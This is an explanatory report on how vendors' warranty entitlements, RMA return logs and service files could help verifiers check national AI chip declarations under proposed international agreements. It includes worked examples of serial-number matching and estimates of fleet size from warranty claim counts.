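# Warranty and return records as a check on AI chip declarations

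## AI chip declarations and why they need a second source

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. Companies need thousands of these chips to train a leading model, and only a handful of firms can make them, so researchers who study possible international agreements on AI tend to begin with the hardware. A government that knows where another country's chips are can then ask what they are being used for. That information would come from a chip declaration, a formal statement by a state or company of which AI chips it holds, how many, and where. The declaration goes to a verifier, the international or national body that checks it.

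Companies that sell AI chips and servers (vendors) keep records of which customers are owed repairs, and they log returns of failed parts, often by serial number. A verifier might be able to check a declaration against these records, which the declaring party did not write. No agreement or agency appears to do this today, so the evidence for and against the idea comes from proposals, vendors' terms, export-control cases and the practice of older arms-control treaties.

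### What a declaration would contain

The most concrete description of a chip declaration is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for a coalition led by the United States and China. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and their treaty is meant to stop anyone from building it. Nobody has signed it, and they concede that the political will does not yet exist, but the register of chips at its centre would also suit a much milder agreement.

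Under Article V of the draft, each government must find every "covered chip cluster" on its territory and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. A cluster is covered if its chips total more than 16 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100, and stand together or share a fast network. Large pooled memory can also put a cluster over the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Servers commonly hold eight H100s, so two servers are exactly at the limit and three in one building exceed it.

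Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the government must file a register of these clusters with a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, and update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they connect to one another, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Anyone planning to move AI chips, inside a country or across a border, must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. The office may also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held a chip at each step. Broken chips count as working ones until the office has certified their destruction. Under Article VI, tracking of a new chip starts at the factory and continues until the chip is installed in a declared cluster.

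Two papers on verification describe similar systems in less legal detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a registry, updated at every sale, in which owners and data-centre operators record their chips and the chips' locations. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the expected chips is there. Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be running in under a year, assuming worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, but they say they have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates.

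*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research organisation RAND, proposes that large owners declare both the chips they own and what they run on them. Listing individual chips is not strictly necessary under this scheme but makes checking easier. The verifier would also follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, confirming each one's owner and location through inspections, identifiers that are hard to fake and perhaps video cameras. The scheme is aimed at thousands of chips running for months, a much larger scale than 16 H100-equivalents, and might exempt small users. This difference in scale matters for any use of vendor records, because records good enough to reveal 5,000 missing chips may be useless for finding 20.

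### A declaration can be correct and still incomplete

Baker and colleagues say a declaration should be both correct and complete. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the declared address and counting the chips. Completeness is harder to test, because inspectors have no address to visit for a chip the declaring party left off the list.

Random sampling can find hidden chips only if the sample comes from a list written by someone other than the country being checked. Suppose a country holds 100,000 chips and has hidden 1,000 of them. If the verifier draws 300 serial numbers at random from the manufacturers' list of everything shipped to that country, and can trace each one, the chance that the sample includes at least one hidden chip is about 95% (one minus 0.99 to the power 300). If the verifier samples from the country's own register instead, the chance is zero however many it draws,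 because the hidden chips aren't on it. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any of the proposals.

Experience with nuclear verification also suggests that declarations need a second source. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks states' declarations of nuclear material, but Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work. They also argue that a cheating state will exploit whichever part of a verification scheme is least likely to catch it, so the scheme is about as good as its weakest part. Excellent inspections at declared sites do not help much if the check that declarations are complete is poor.

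A verifier could look for hidden data centres directly, using satellites or the power grid. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic because of distributed training, in which several distant sites work on one model. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They conclude that a verifier should track chips and treat the search for secret data centres as a supplement.

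New chips are much easier to track than old ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could begin the record there. When they wrote, millions of chips had already left those plants, and the pair knew of no central tracking of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. They call existing chips a challenge and suggest that verifiers could "perhaps" confirm the owners and locations of many of them after the fact. Because no inspector watched those chips leave the factory, a verifier can learn about their early history only from witnesses or from records that companies kept for their own purposes.

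### The chain of sale

Those records are spread across a chain of companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the processors, and other firms supply the memory that sits beside them. The finished chip goes onto a board or module. Server builders such as Dell, Supermicro or Lenovo put the modules into servers, or into whole racks that work as one machine. Some servers go straight to a large buyer, while others pass through a distributor or reseller first. The chain ends with the operator, the company or agency that runs the machines. The operator may own neither the machines nor the building. For example, a cloud company may lease the servers, house them in another firm's data centre and rent them out by the hour.

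Each seller knows its own customer better than the customer's customer, whom it may not know at all. The chipmaker can list the modules it sold to a server builder, and the server builder knows which reseller bought the server, but the operator's name may appear only in the reseller's records. The module and the server also have different serial numbers.

In an appendix on finding chips, Scher and colleagues propose as their main cross-check that authorities obtain the past few years' sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server builders and compare them with the clusters that owners have declared. National authorities would see complete records, while foreign inspectors could spot-check small samples. Scher and colleagues expect this to work even for secret state projects, because a classified programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

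Manufacturers' sales records are a plausible check on a country that buys its chips abroad. They are a much weaker check on a country that buys from a domestic vendor, because a government that wants to hide chips may be able to pressure the vendor that keeps the records. Scher and colleagues list Huawei among the manufacturers whose records they would want, but they don't discuss this problem. Smuggling also weakens the method. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had likely already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the width of that range suggests that sales records alone can't establish how many chips a country has.

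### How an honest declaration goes out of date

Sales records have another limit, even when they are accurate and the vendor is independent. They describe hardware only as of the day of sale, just as a register describes it only as of the day of filing, and hardware keeps moving after both dates.

Chip declarations usually become outdated because chips fail. When an accelerator breaks under warranty, the operator typically sends back the faulty part and receives a replacement with a different serial number. The number of chips in the building stays the same, so a count still matches the register, but one entry now lists a part that is no longer there. Under advance replacement, the vendor ships the new part before the old one comes back, so the operator holds both for a while. The draft treaty would count both, because it counts a broken chip until someone certifies its destruction.

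If an operator has 100,000 accelerators and 2% of them need replacing each year (an illustrative rate), about 490 serial numbers in its register would be wrong by the end of a 90-day reporting period. An inspector who then checked 300 entries at random would have roughly a 77% chance of finding at least one mismatch, although the operator had done nothing improper. Those 490 chips are also about 30 times the size of the smallest cluster that the draft is supposed to control. An operator that wanted to cheat could report diverted chips (chips moved to an undeclared user or country) as failed and returned. The two cases would look alike to an inspector in the data hall, who could tell them apart by using the vendor's log of the return if it holds both the old and the new serial number.

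Resale and relocation also make declarations less accurate. Operators sell older machines when better ones arrive, and Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at typically only a few years. Leased servers go back to the lessor, and companies acquire hardware when they buy other companies, or move racks between sites. Owners should report each of these changes, and Scher and Thiergart's registry depends on them sending an update at every sale. Some will forget, and others, particularly small buyers of second-hand servers, will not know that they had to.

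The draft treaty requires notice and approval before chips are moved, which would keep the register more current than any quarterly update. This rule suits repairs poorly. Article V covers any planned transfer of AI chips, so on a plain reading an operator would have to wait 14 days before returning a failed accelerator to the vendor, and the vendor would have to wait before sending a replacement. The treaty makes an exception for safety or security emergencies but not for routine service. Article VI presumes approval for transfers between members, which reduces the uncertainty but not the delay. A vendor's depot with more than 16 H100-equivalents of spares would also seem to be a covered cluster. Negotiators could fix these problems with an annex on repairs, which would probably have to rely on the vendors' return logs.

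The first register would have gaps too. Article V sets a 120-day deadline for all covered clusters, but in their appendix Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents to take two years. On that timetable, a government acting in good faith would omit many of its small clusters from its first declaration.

### Service records in the existing proposals

The appendix's list of methods for locating chips does not include warranty entitlements or return logs. It mentions repair as one part of the black market that authorities should watch, alongside smuggling networks. Scher and Thiergart's longer list, which runs from satellite images and financial intelligence to documents that record each transfer along the supply chain, also omits service records. They warn that basic serial numbers will not stand up to an adversary, who can copy a number onto another part,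 and this applies to any scheme that relies on them. Baker and colleagues come closest to the idea, suggesting that documents that data-centre suppliers disclose privately could help to reveal hidden sites. Those documents could include warranty files, though they do not mention them, and they class the method as a supplement because it is limited in scope or open to evasion.

Service records would help only if they showed something about a chip's holder after the sale that neither the register nor the sales ledger shows, and did so for enough chips to matter. Vendors would also have to be able to share them. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, which expose models and code, but a vendor's service files reveal who its customers are and how often its products fail. The draft treaty obliges the Coalition Technical Body to protect commercial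 secrets, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the governments of the United States and China. Under those terms, an American or Chinese server builder that shared its files would be giving its customer list to the other country's government, if domestic law allowed it to share them at all.

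## How a warranty and a return create a record

Vendors keep service records for commercial reasons, not to track where chips are. A support engineer needs to know whether a caller has paid for help, and a warehouse clerk needs to match a returned part to a claim. A verifier can therefore use only the ownership and location details that these tasks require.

Nvidia publishes its service procedures in some detail, so its own DGX server is convenient to follow from sale to repair. The DGX H100 contains eight H100s. Servers from Gigabyte or Dell can contain the same chips, but other parties handle their repairs.

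### Serial numbers of chips, boards and servers

The number most people call a GPU's serial number identifies its board, the module or card that carries the processor and its memory. The server has a separate serial number. Nvidia prints the board's number on a label with a bar code (Nvidia, 2023). Administrators can also read it remotely, with the nvidia-smi software tool or through the management controllers built into Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers.

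The same tool shows two other identifiers, the UUID, an electronic identifier for the GPU, and the PCI bus ID, which gives the GPU's position in the server. Nvidia recommends these two to administrators who want a consistent way to address a GPU. The bus ID would be a bad choice for a chip register, because a replacement in the same slot takes over the same ID and the swap would leave no trace. The other identifiers change according to what the technician replaces:

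| What the technician replaces | GPU UUIDs | Board serial numbers | Server serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU board | One changes | One changes | Stays the same |
| All eight GPU boards | All change | All change | Stays the same |
| The whole server, GPUs included | All change | All change | Changes |
| The server, with the old GPU boards moved across | Stay the same | Stay the same | Changes |

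Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) lets the company choose whether to send a full replacement product or just a part, so a single fault could change one serial number in the operator's register or nine. A register that listed only servers would stay accurate through most GPU repairs, but an operator could then take the GPUs out of a declared server without making any entry wrong.

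### The entitlement puts a customer's name on file

The service record begins at purchase. A DGX buyer must take out a support plan with the machine, and Nvidia currently includes three years of support in the initial purchase. Nvidia then emails the buyer a certificate of support entitlement. Nvidia lists its main fields as an entitlement date, a term with start and end dates, and a code called a Product Activation Key, or PAK ID. The entitlement belongs to a company rather than an individual. Nvidia's staff use it to identify the account, the product and, "when applicable", the serial number.

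Other paperwork records where a DGX is. Buyers of systems with more than four GPUs must pay for installation, which involves a site survey form. Nvidia doesn't have to service a machine the customer hasn't registered. Customers who move their equipment have to tell Nvidia, which needs a correct address to deliver parts by the next business day. An operator who depends on quick repairs has a reason to keep the address current, but one who has secretly moved a machine can give up the repairs.

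A company that resells a machine can't transfer its entitlement, and under the DGX terms the service ends when the machine passes to someone else. The second owner therefore has nothing to register. Unless someone tells Nvidia about the sale, its records will presumably show the original buyer as the holder until the term runs out.

### Entitlements without serial numbers

Companies that run Nvidia chips in other builders' servers can also buy support from Nvidia. Nvidia sells packages for the H100 and its successors in the SXM form, a module made for purpose-built servers (Nvidia, 2025). Its broadest package excludes plug-in cards, known as PCIe GPUs. The GPU packages come with an "Account Level Entitlement", which attaches the support to the customer's account and not to particular machines. A separate package for networking equipment has a cluster-level entitlement.

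These packages depend on a count of chips rather than a list of them. Under the terms in Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025), the customer and an Nvidia account manager count the customer's products in a joint inventory audit. They repeat the audit every year in a "true-up", and the customer must report each calendar year's purchases within 15 days after the year ends. Nvidia may ask for more documents or audit the site. A customer found to have underpaid by more than 5% also pays for the audit.

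Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s on its account and its government declares 7,000. The other 3,000 could be in a subsidiary's data centre abroad, or the company could have sold or hidden them. If the account listed serial numbers, the verifier could look for those 3,000 in other countries' declarations and ask the company about any that were missing. With only a total, the verifier has to accept the company's explanation or start an investigation. It also can't draw a random sample of chips from the vendor's list, and an inspector who found an H100 in an undeclared building couldn't trace it to an account.

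The count also has weaknesses. A chip bought in early January might not appear in Nvidia's support records until the middle of the following January, far too late for the draft treaty's 90-day updates. Customers also pay for what they report, so a shortfall in the count might mean that they left products out to save money, rather than that chips were diverted.

Serial numbers may still be recorded. The customer must provide "accurate and up-to-date inventory records" and register products with their installation address "as applicable", and a large operator's inventory would normally list individual parts. But the terms don't require serial numbers in the true-up, so a verifier couldn't assume that Nvidia had kept them.

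### From a fault to an RMA number

When a GPU in the DGX starts to fail, the operator opens a support case, usually through Nvidia's online portal. Nvidia gives the case a number and automatically links it to the customer's account. Nvidia's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide* lists what customers should have ready, starting with the product number, serial number, entitlement or PAK ID. The "or" suggests that a customer can open a case without giving the serial number of the part that failed.

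A support case is likely to contain the serial number of a failed GPU even when the entitlement behind it doesn't, because the diagnosis usually records it. In Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), a guide for data-centre GPUs, the company asks customers to run two programs and attach the results to any request for a return. One collects system logs and the output of nvidia-smi, which can include board serial numbers. The other, the Field Diagnostic, tests the GPU's processing, data transfers and memory. According to Nvidia's older *Tesla Troubleshooting Guide*, the name of the file it produces contains both the test result and a serial number.

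If the diagnostic finds nothing wrong, Nvidia asks the customer to try the GPU in a different server, to see whether the fault follows the board, and to describe the failure, including which application was running at the time. These files can therefore reveal something about how a chip was used as well as who had it, which will make operators less willing to let a verifier read them.

Nvidia issues an RMA (return merchandise authorisation) only after one of its engineers confirms that the customer has an entitlement and that the part needs replacing. The customer must mark anything it sends back with the RMA number. It can follow the return in the portal, which also shows past issues, according to Nvidia (2020). An operator could therefore show a verifier its own repair history, but the verifier would still want Nvidia to confirm that nothing was missing.

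Nvidia's public documents don't specify which fields an RMA entry contains, or whether it pairs the old serial number with the new one. The entry probably does pair them, because Nvidia has to know which replacement to charge for when a customer fails to return the old part. But a verifier who planned to use RMA logs to explain changed serial numbers would have to check this with each vendor.

### The swap and the return

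Nvidia normally sends DGX customers a replacement before it receives the failed part. Under the DGX terms, the customer has ten days from delivery of the replacement to hand the failed part to the carrier. After that, the customer is treated as having bought the replacement, and Nvidia or the reseller sends an invoice at the list price, unless Nvidia has agreed in writing to extend the deadline or waive the return.

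Intel gives advance replacements only to its distributors and some of its partners, who have 30 days to return the failed part. Its other customers have to send the part back first. Nvidia also requires this for its networking products when the customer has no support contract, and calls it a Factory RMA.

During the ten-day return window, a large operator could accumulate enough failed chips to exceed the draft treaty's threshold. At the illustrative 2% replacement rate used earlier, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 2,000 a year. If it took the full ten days to return each one, it would have around 55 failed chips awaiting return at any time, more than three times the 16 H100-equivalents at which the draft's rules begin. With Intel's 30-day window, it would have about 160.

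The invoice rule also allows an operator to acquire an extra GPU by reporting a fault, paying for the replacement and keeping the old board. This may be legitimate, but the purchase would appear in the RMA log and the invoices, so a verifier who checked only the original sales orders could miss it. Nvidia may also refund the customer when it can't repair or replace a part, and the log would then show a returned serial number with no replacement.

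Replacing a GPU can produce better evidence of location than any form. Nvidia lists the parts of a DGX H100 that customers can replace themselves, including fans, power supplies, drives and memory modules. GPUs are not on the list, so an engineer from Nvidia or its agent would normally visit to install one. Most location data in a service file comes from the operator, but the engineer's report comes from someone who saw the machine. It shows that a particular server was at a particular address on a certain day. It provides little evidence about the rest of the building, and Nvidia offers on-site service only in some places.

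Records of the returned board are the hardest for outsiders to see. Nvidia may use new or refurbished parts for DGX repairs, so a board returned by one customer could be repaired and sent to another. The same serial number would then appear legitimately in two customers' histories, and a verifier would have to compare dates to avoid mistaking it for a copied number. A repair workshop might also put a new processor on an old board, so the chip could change while the printed number stayed the same.

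Vendors can also reject a return. Under the *Enterprise Products Warranty Information* of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, the company may refuse warranty service or charge for the repair if its inspection finds that the customer caused the damage. An RMA number therefore shows only that the vendor agreed to take a part back. A verifier would also need the vendor's workshop and scrap records to learn whether the part was returned to the customer, sent to someone else or shredded.

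### Customers who keep the failed part

Some operators, such as government agencies and banks, can't let a part that may hold sensitive data leave the building. Nvidia sells them media retention services, which let them keep the failed component and still receive a replacement. Nvidia's *Value Add Support Services* describes two versions. One applies only to solid-state drives in DGX systems, and the other, Comprehensive Media Retention, is available for DGX systems and networking switches.

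It is not quite clear whether the comprehensive version includes GPU boards. Nvidia's *Media Retention Services* (2023), a datasheet available as a copy on a third-party site, allows customers to keep defective media "in all components within the covered system". The 2020 edition, hosted by the software company Altair, has the same wording. Neither mentions GPUs. Nvidia's March 2026 datasheet for DGX support uses the broader phrase "retain products during an RMA action".

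The most explicit document is Nvidia's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018), which covers the first DGX. One of the two programmes it describes let customers who were upgrading to a newer generation of GPU pay to keep the old "GPU sled", the tray that held the GPUs, because of "security and media retention concerns". So Nvidia has accepted that customers may have security reasons for keeping GPUs, at least in an upgrade.

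The comprehensive service probably includes GPU boards. The British reseller Scan says in its listing for the *NVIDIA PNY DGX A100 3-Year Comprehensive Media Retention Service* that this service excludes solid-state drives, which need the other one. Besides the drives, the main parts of a DGX that hold customer data are the memory modules and the GPU boards, and "all components" would be an odd phrase for memory modules alone. But Nvidia's datasheets refer to "eligible components" without listing them, so a verifier would have to ask Nvidia what is covered. Each distributor also decides whether to offer the service.

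A service that let operators keep failed boards would affect a chip count, because an operator would gain a new GPU at each failure while the old one stayed in the building. The vendor would have a record of a replacement with no return. Nobody at Nvidia would examine the old board, so the only evidence that it had failed would be diagnostic files the operator had sent. The customers most likely to pay for this service are those with secrets to protect, which may include the state programmes that a verifier would most want to check.

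DGX customers can also buy spare parts and store them on site. They manage this stock themselves, so an operator could install a spare and report the failure later. For a time, the serial numbers in the machine would differ from those in the vendor's records.

### When another company built the server

In a DGX repair, one company holds the customer's name, the case, the diagnosis and the RMA. When the server comes from another builder, these records are split between companies. Nvidia will help customers who have a support package troubleshoot a GPU in such a server, but if the GPU is faulty, the customer "must process an RMA through the respective OEM" (original equipment manufacturer, meaning the server builder). Similarly, the system's manufacturer covers any Intel product sold as part of a computer.

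Gigabyte tells customers to take warranty questions to the distributor or integrator that sold them the server, and acts as the service provider only for customers who bought directly from it. It also says that GPUs are covered by the original manufacturer's warranty terms or those of the purchase order. Together, the two companies' terms imply that the chipmaker may set the conditions for a GPU repair while the seller deals with the customer. As with sales, the distributor may be the only party that has the operator's name.

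Gigabyte's warranty start dates could help a verifier when equipment needs installation on site. The warranty normally runs from the invoice date, which doesn't show where the server went, but for this equipment it starts when the system is installed and commissioned at the customer's premises. Someone must therefore have recorded that a particular system was running there on a particular day.

Dell handles more of the work itself. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* explains how engineers can identify the failed GPU in a PowerEdge server from the nvidia-smi output a customer sends in. Dell's *Resolving Critical Xid Error with NVIDIA T4 GPU* describes how a fault in a server with a smaller Nvidia GPU was diagnosed using Nvidia's bug report and Field Diagnostic. These are the same files as in a DGX repair, but here Dell has them.

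Smaller firms keep similar records. Exxact, an American company that assembles GPU servers, cites its own support tickets throughout its troubleshooting article *GPU Hardware Failure*. More than 90 of them support its advice to replace a faulty GPU through an RMA or an advance replacement. A verifier who asked only the largest vendors for their logs would miss companies like Exxact.

Nvidia presumably learns of many of these failures when the server builder makes its own warranty claim for the board. That claim would contain the board's serial number, but the builder has no obvious need to name the operator, so Nvidia could know that a certain H100 had failed in a Dell server without knowing whose data centre it was in. If the operator also has an Nvidia support package, Nvidia knows the operator's name, its total number of GPUs and perhaps the installation address, while the builder has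 the serial numbers of the old and new boards. A verifier would need both companies' files and a shared identifier to connect them.

Networking equipment is an exception, because Nvidia replaces its own switches directly for customers with these packages, whoever built the servers. Its service files could show that a company runs a large cluster even when another vendor handles every GPU repair, but not how many GPUs the switches connect.

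### AMD's serial number lookup

Only the vendor and its customer can open the systems that hold these records. Anyone can check a product's warranty through a form on Nvidia's *Enterprise Support Services* page, but a warranty check is not a record of who has the product. The closest thing to a service that a verifier could use to check a particular chip comes from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, and it covers manufacturing, not repairs.

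AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes a service that lets customers look up a device by its serial number. They can scan a bar code, type in the number, or connect their own software to the service. It accepts AMD's Public Serial Number and the Processor Product Identification Number, among other identifiers. It returns a hardware bill of materials, a file that traces the device to its factory, production lot, wafer and the chip's position on that wafer. AMD signs the file cryptographically, so any alteration can be detected. A second function lets someone who already has such a file check it against AMD's records.

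A warranty lookup would help only partly against the faked serial numbers that Scher and Thiergart warn about. It would catch an operator who invented serial numbers to pad a declaration, but not one who copied a real chip's number onto a different chip, unless the verifier also compared the manufacturing details with the chip itself or found the same number at another site.

The service has two larger limits for checking declarations. AMD says the service initially focuses on "AMD silicon components", with subsystems and reference designs to follow, and doesn't say whether this includes its AI accelerators. The fields it lists also cover a chip only until it leaves the factory, so they include no buyer, address or repair history. A verifier could submit every serial number in a declaration and learn that each belonged to a genuine AMD chip, but the lookup would not reveal any chips the operator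 had left out.

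## Matching vendor records against a declaration

A verifier can compare vendors' files with the register chip by chip if the files contain serial numbers. If they contain only totals, such as how many failed chips a customer returned in a year, the verifier can still check whether the total is plausible for the number of chips the customer declared. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative, except those taken from a named study.

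### Comparing serial numbers

Suppose a vendor sold 1,012 chips to a site and the operator declared 1,000 of them. Later, 30 of the declared chips failed and the vendor replaced them, but the operator did not update its register. The vendor's sales ledger and return log together show which chips should now be at the site. They are the 1,012 original chips, minus the 30 returned, plus the 30 replacements, so the total is still 1,012.

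Comparing that list with the register gives three groups:

| Where the serial number appears | Chips | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's list and register | 970 | Correct entries |
| Register only | 30 | Failed chips that the vendor now has back |
| Vendor's list only | 42 | 30 replacements, and 12 chips the operator never declared |

If the return log records both the old and the new serial number, the verifier can match each replacement to the chip it replaced. One late update then explains 60 of the 72 discrepancies, and the verifier has to ask about the other 12. The counts are the same if the vendor and the operator compare encrypted lists and disclose only the mismatches.

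The 12 chips don't prove that anyone cheated. The operator may have sold them or be keeping them as spares in a storeroom. The vendor may have refunded a faulty batch and recorded the refund in its accounts but not in its return log. The verifier can ask where the chips are, inspect them, and search other declarations for their serial numbers. Twelve H100s on their own would be below the draft treaty's limit of 16, but the same proportion of a 100,000-chip site would be about 1,200.

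The sales ledger alone would also have revealed these 12 chips. The vendor originally sold every chip in the out-of-date register, so all 1,000 entries match the ledger, and the repairs go unnoticed until an inspector reads the serial numbers in the racks. If the operator had kept its register up to date, its 30 replacement chips would be missing from the ledger, and 42 chips in the ledger would be missing from its register. A verifier with only sales records would therefore find more discrepancies for a careful operator than for a careless one, and the return log corrects this.

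### Failed chips that are still on site

Advance replacement makes the comparison harder for a few days after each failure. Suppose the vendor has shipped all 30 replacements but has received only 25 of the failed chips, because the other five are waiting for the carrier. The vendor's list for the site now has 1,017 entries. Of these, 975 match the register, including the five failed chips, and the same 42 are undeclared. The gap between the two totals has grown from 12 to 17, although the operator has no more working chips than before.

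A verifier can keep each failed chip on the site's list until the vendor's warehouse logs its arrival, and count the chip and its replacement as one working chip in the meantime. It would raise a query only if the warehouse had not logged the failed chip by the end of the return window, plus some time for shipping. If the customer has kept the old board, the list should include both the old board and its replacement.

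Claims can also reach the log late because, according to Wu's *A review on coarse warranty data and analysis*, manufacturers often take time to check them first, though the delay is commonly less than three months. Analysts either leave out the most recent claims or use past delays to estimate how many are still missing. Wu describes one convention in which a report made in the middle of a month covers claims made up to the end of the second-last month. This misses only claims that took more than six weeks to enter.

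A verifier could similarly compare both lists as they stood 90 days earlier. Otherwise, at a 1,000-chip site with a 3% yearly replacement rate, replacements not yet in the vendor's database could add about seven mismatches to the 12 chips that really need explaining. The recording delay may be much shorter for AI chips, since the vendor issues an RMA number before it ships anything, but a verifier would want to measure it before treating recent mismatches as suspicious.

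Researchers studying maintenance have already done something close to serial matching on real data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States ran the Titan supercomputer from 2012 to 2019, and its administrators logged when they installed and removed each GPU and when it failed. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) used the serial numbers to link these logs into a monthly history of each position in the machine. The researchers first had to resolve overlapping installation and removal records that made two GPUs appear to occupy one position. They also kept only the first period of service for GPUs that staff had moved and reused as replacements.

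About 16% of all the GPUs used in Titan over its lifetime moved between nodes, the individual computers that make up the machine, according to *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025). These moves wouldn't affect a register that lists chips by site, but a register that listed them by server or rack would soon be wrong. Titan was also an easy case, because one laboratory kept the logs for one machine and had no reason to hide anything. A verifier would have to combine files from several companies.

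### Estimating a stock from the number of claims

Vendors that sell support by account may have no complete list of serial numbers. The number of warranty claims can still provide some evidence about how many chips a customer has, because larger fleets have more failures:

expected claims = N × r × c × t

Dividing the actual number of claims by r × c × t gives an estimate of N, the number of chips, where r is the share of chips that fail each year and need replacing, c is the claim share (the fraction of failures that the operator reports to the vendor), and t is the time in years.

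Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips, 3% fail each year, and the operator reports every failure. The vendor should receive 300 claims in a year. If it receives 390, the implied stock is 13,000, 3,000 more than the operator declared.

Chance would almost never produce an excess of 90 claims over an expected 300 if claims follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate. Wu notes that analysts of warranty totals commonly assume this distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, or about 17 for 300 claims, so an excess of 90 is 5.2 standard deviations.

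But the verifier doesn't know r and c exactly. If its estimate of r × c is uncertain by 20%, the expected number of claims is uncertain by another 60. The two uncertainties combine to about 62 (the square root of 17² + 60²), so the same excess is only about 1.4 standard deviations. About one honest operator in 13 would have an excess that large.

A bigger fleet doesn't solve this problem. With 100,000 declared chips, the counting noise falls to less than 2% of the expected claims, but the uncertainty in r × c is still 20%. An operator would have to hide about 60,000 chips before the excess claims reached three standard deviations. If the verifier knew r × c to within 5%, hiding about 16,000 would be enough to reach that threshold.

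The value of t can also be wrong. Wu points out that manufacturers often don't know when a product went into service. If the vendor shipped the 10,000 chips evenly over the year, they ran for half a year on average, and the verifier should expect only 150 claims. It therefore needs to know the chip-years in service, which may require installation dates as well as sales dates.

### How often AI chips need replacing

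Published failure rates for AI chips differ widely, mainly because they count different things. *Leto* (2026), a paper on resuming training after a fault, separates failures after which training can restart on the same hardware from "fatal" ones, where the hardware first needs a reset, repair or replacement. It cites data from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs in which a restart could resolve 73% of failures. Some of the remaining failures need only a reset, so not all of them lead to a return.

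*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on actual replacements. It analyzes error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, and 608 H100s. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, and staff replaced four of them, all because they would not start up. The H100s had 1,821 critical errors in 146 days, and staff replaced two because of memory faults. That is roughly one replacement per 3,700 errors on the A100s and one per 900 on the H100s.

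Most of the errors were of types that don't need a new chip. About 60% of the errors on the A100s and 95% on the H100s came from the unit that manages memory access, and a bug in a user's program can cause these. Errors in the links between GPUs, or in the small processor that handles some of the driver's tasks, usually clear when staff reset the GPU or restart the server. When a row of memory is faulty, the GPU marks it and switches to a spare row at the next reset. Nvidia provides this feature in its A100, H100 and Blackwell generations. A chip that runs out of spare rows is a candidate for replacement, and Cui and colleagues recorded eight failed row replacements on the H100s and none on the A100s.

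*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes what staff do after a serious error. They let the other jobs on the server finish, then restart it and check its health. They mark the server as failed only if the restart fails, and it stays marked until someone replaces the GPU. In that version, which included Delta's testing phase, a single GPU caused 99% of the 38,905 errors of one type, so a verifier who estimated the number of chips from error logs would be badly misled.

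Studies of large training runs mostly report interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78% of them. Faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 22.9% of all interruptions, and faulty GPU computation caused another 7.4%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a 504-GPU cluster. It also cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 30 minutes, which is a similar rate per GPU. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher rate from IBM, whose hardware failed at 2–5% per month (24–60% a year), with many cases needing vendor repair, but this rate covers hardware in general.

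Titan's GPUs are much older, and estimates of their failure rate differ by a factor of about ten. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rate of about 0.3 failures per GPU per year, based on an average life of 2.8 years before failure. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper on predicting failures, uses a cleaned dataset of 19,319 Titan GPUs. About 22% of them failed at least once in nearly seven years, 1,127 by losing their connection to the server and 3,093 with uncorrectable memory errors. That is at least 3% a year, and more if many of the GPUs served for only part of the period.

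Converted to the same unit, the rates are as follows. The conversion for the Meta job assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Fleet | Event | Events per 100 GPUs per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s | Critical errors | About 1,350 | Cui and colleagues |
| Delta, 608 H100s | Critical errors | About 750 | Cui and colleagues |
| 504 GPUs | Training failures | About 22 | *From Detection to Recovery* |
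| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions caused by hardware | About 8 | *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* |
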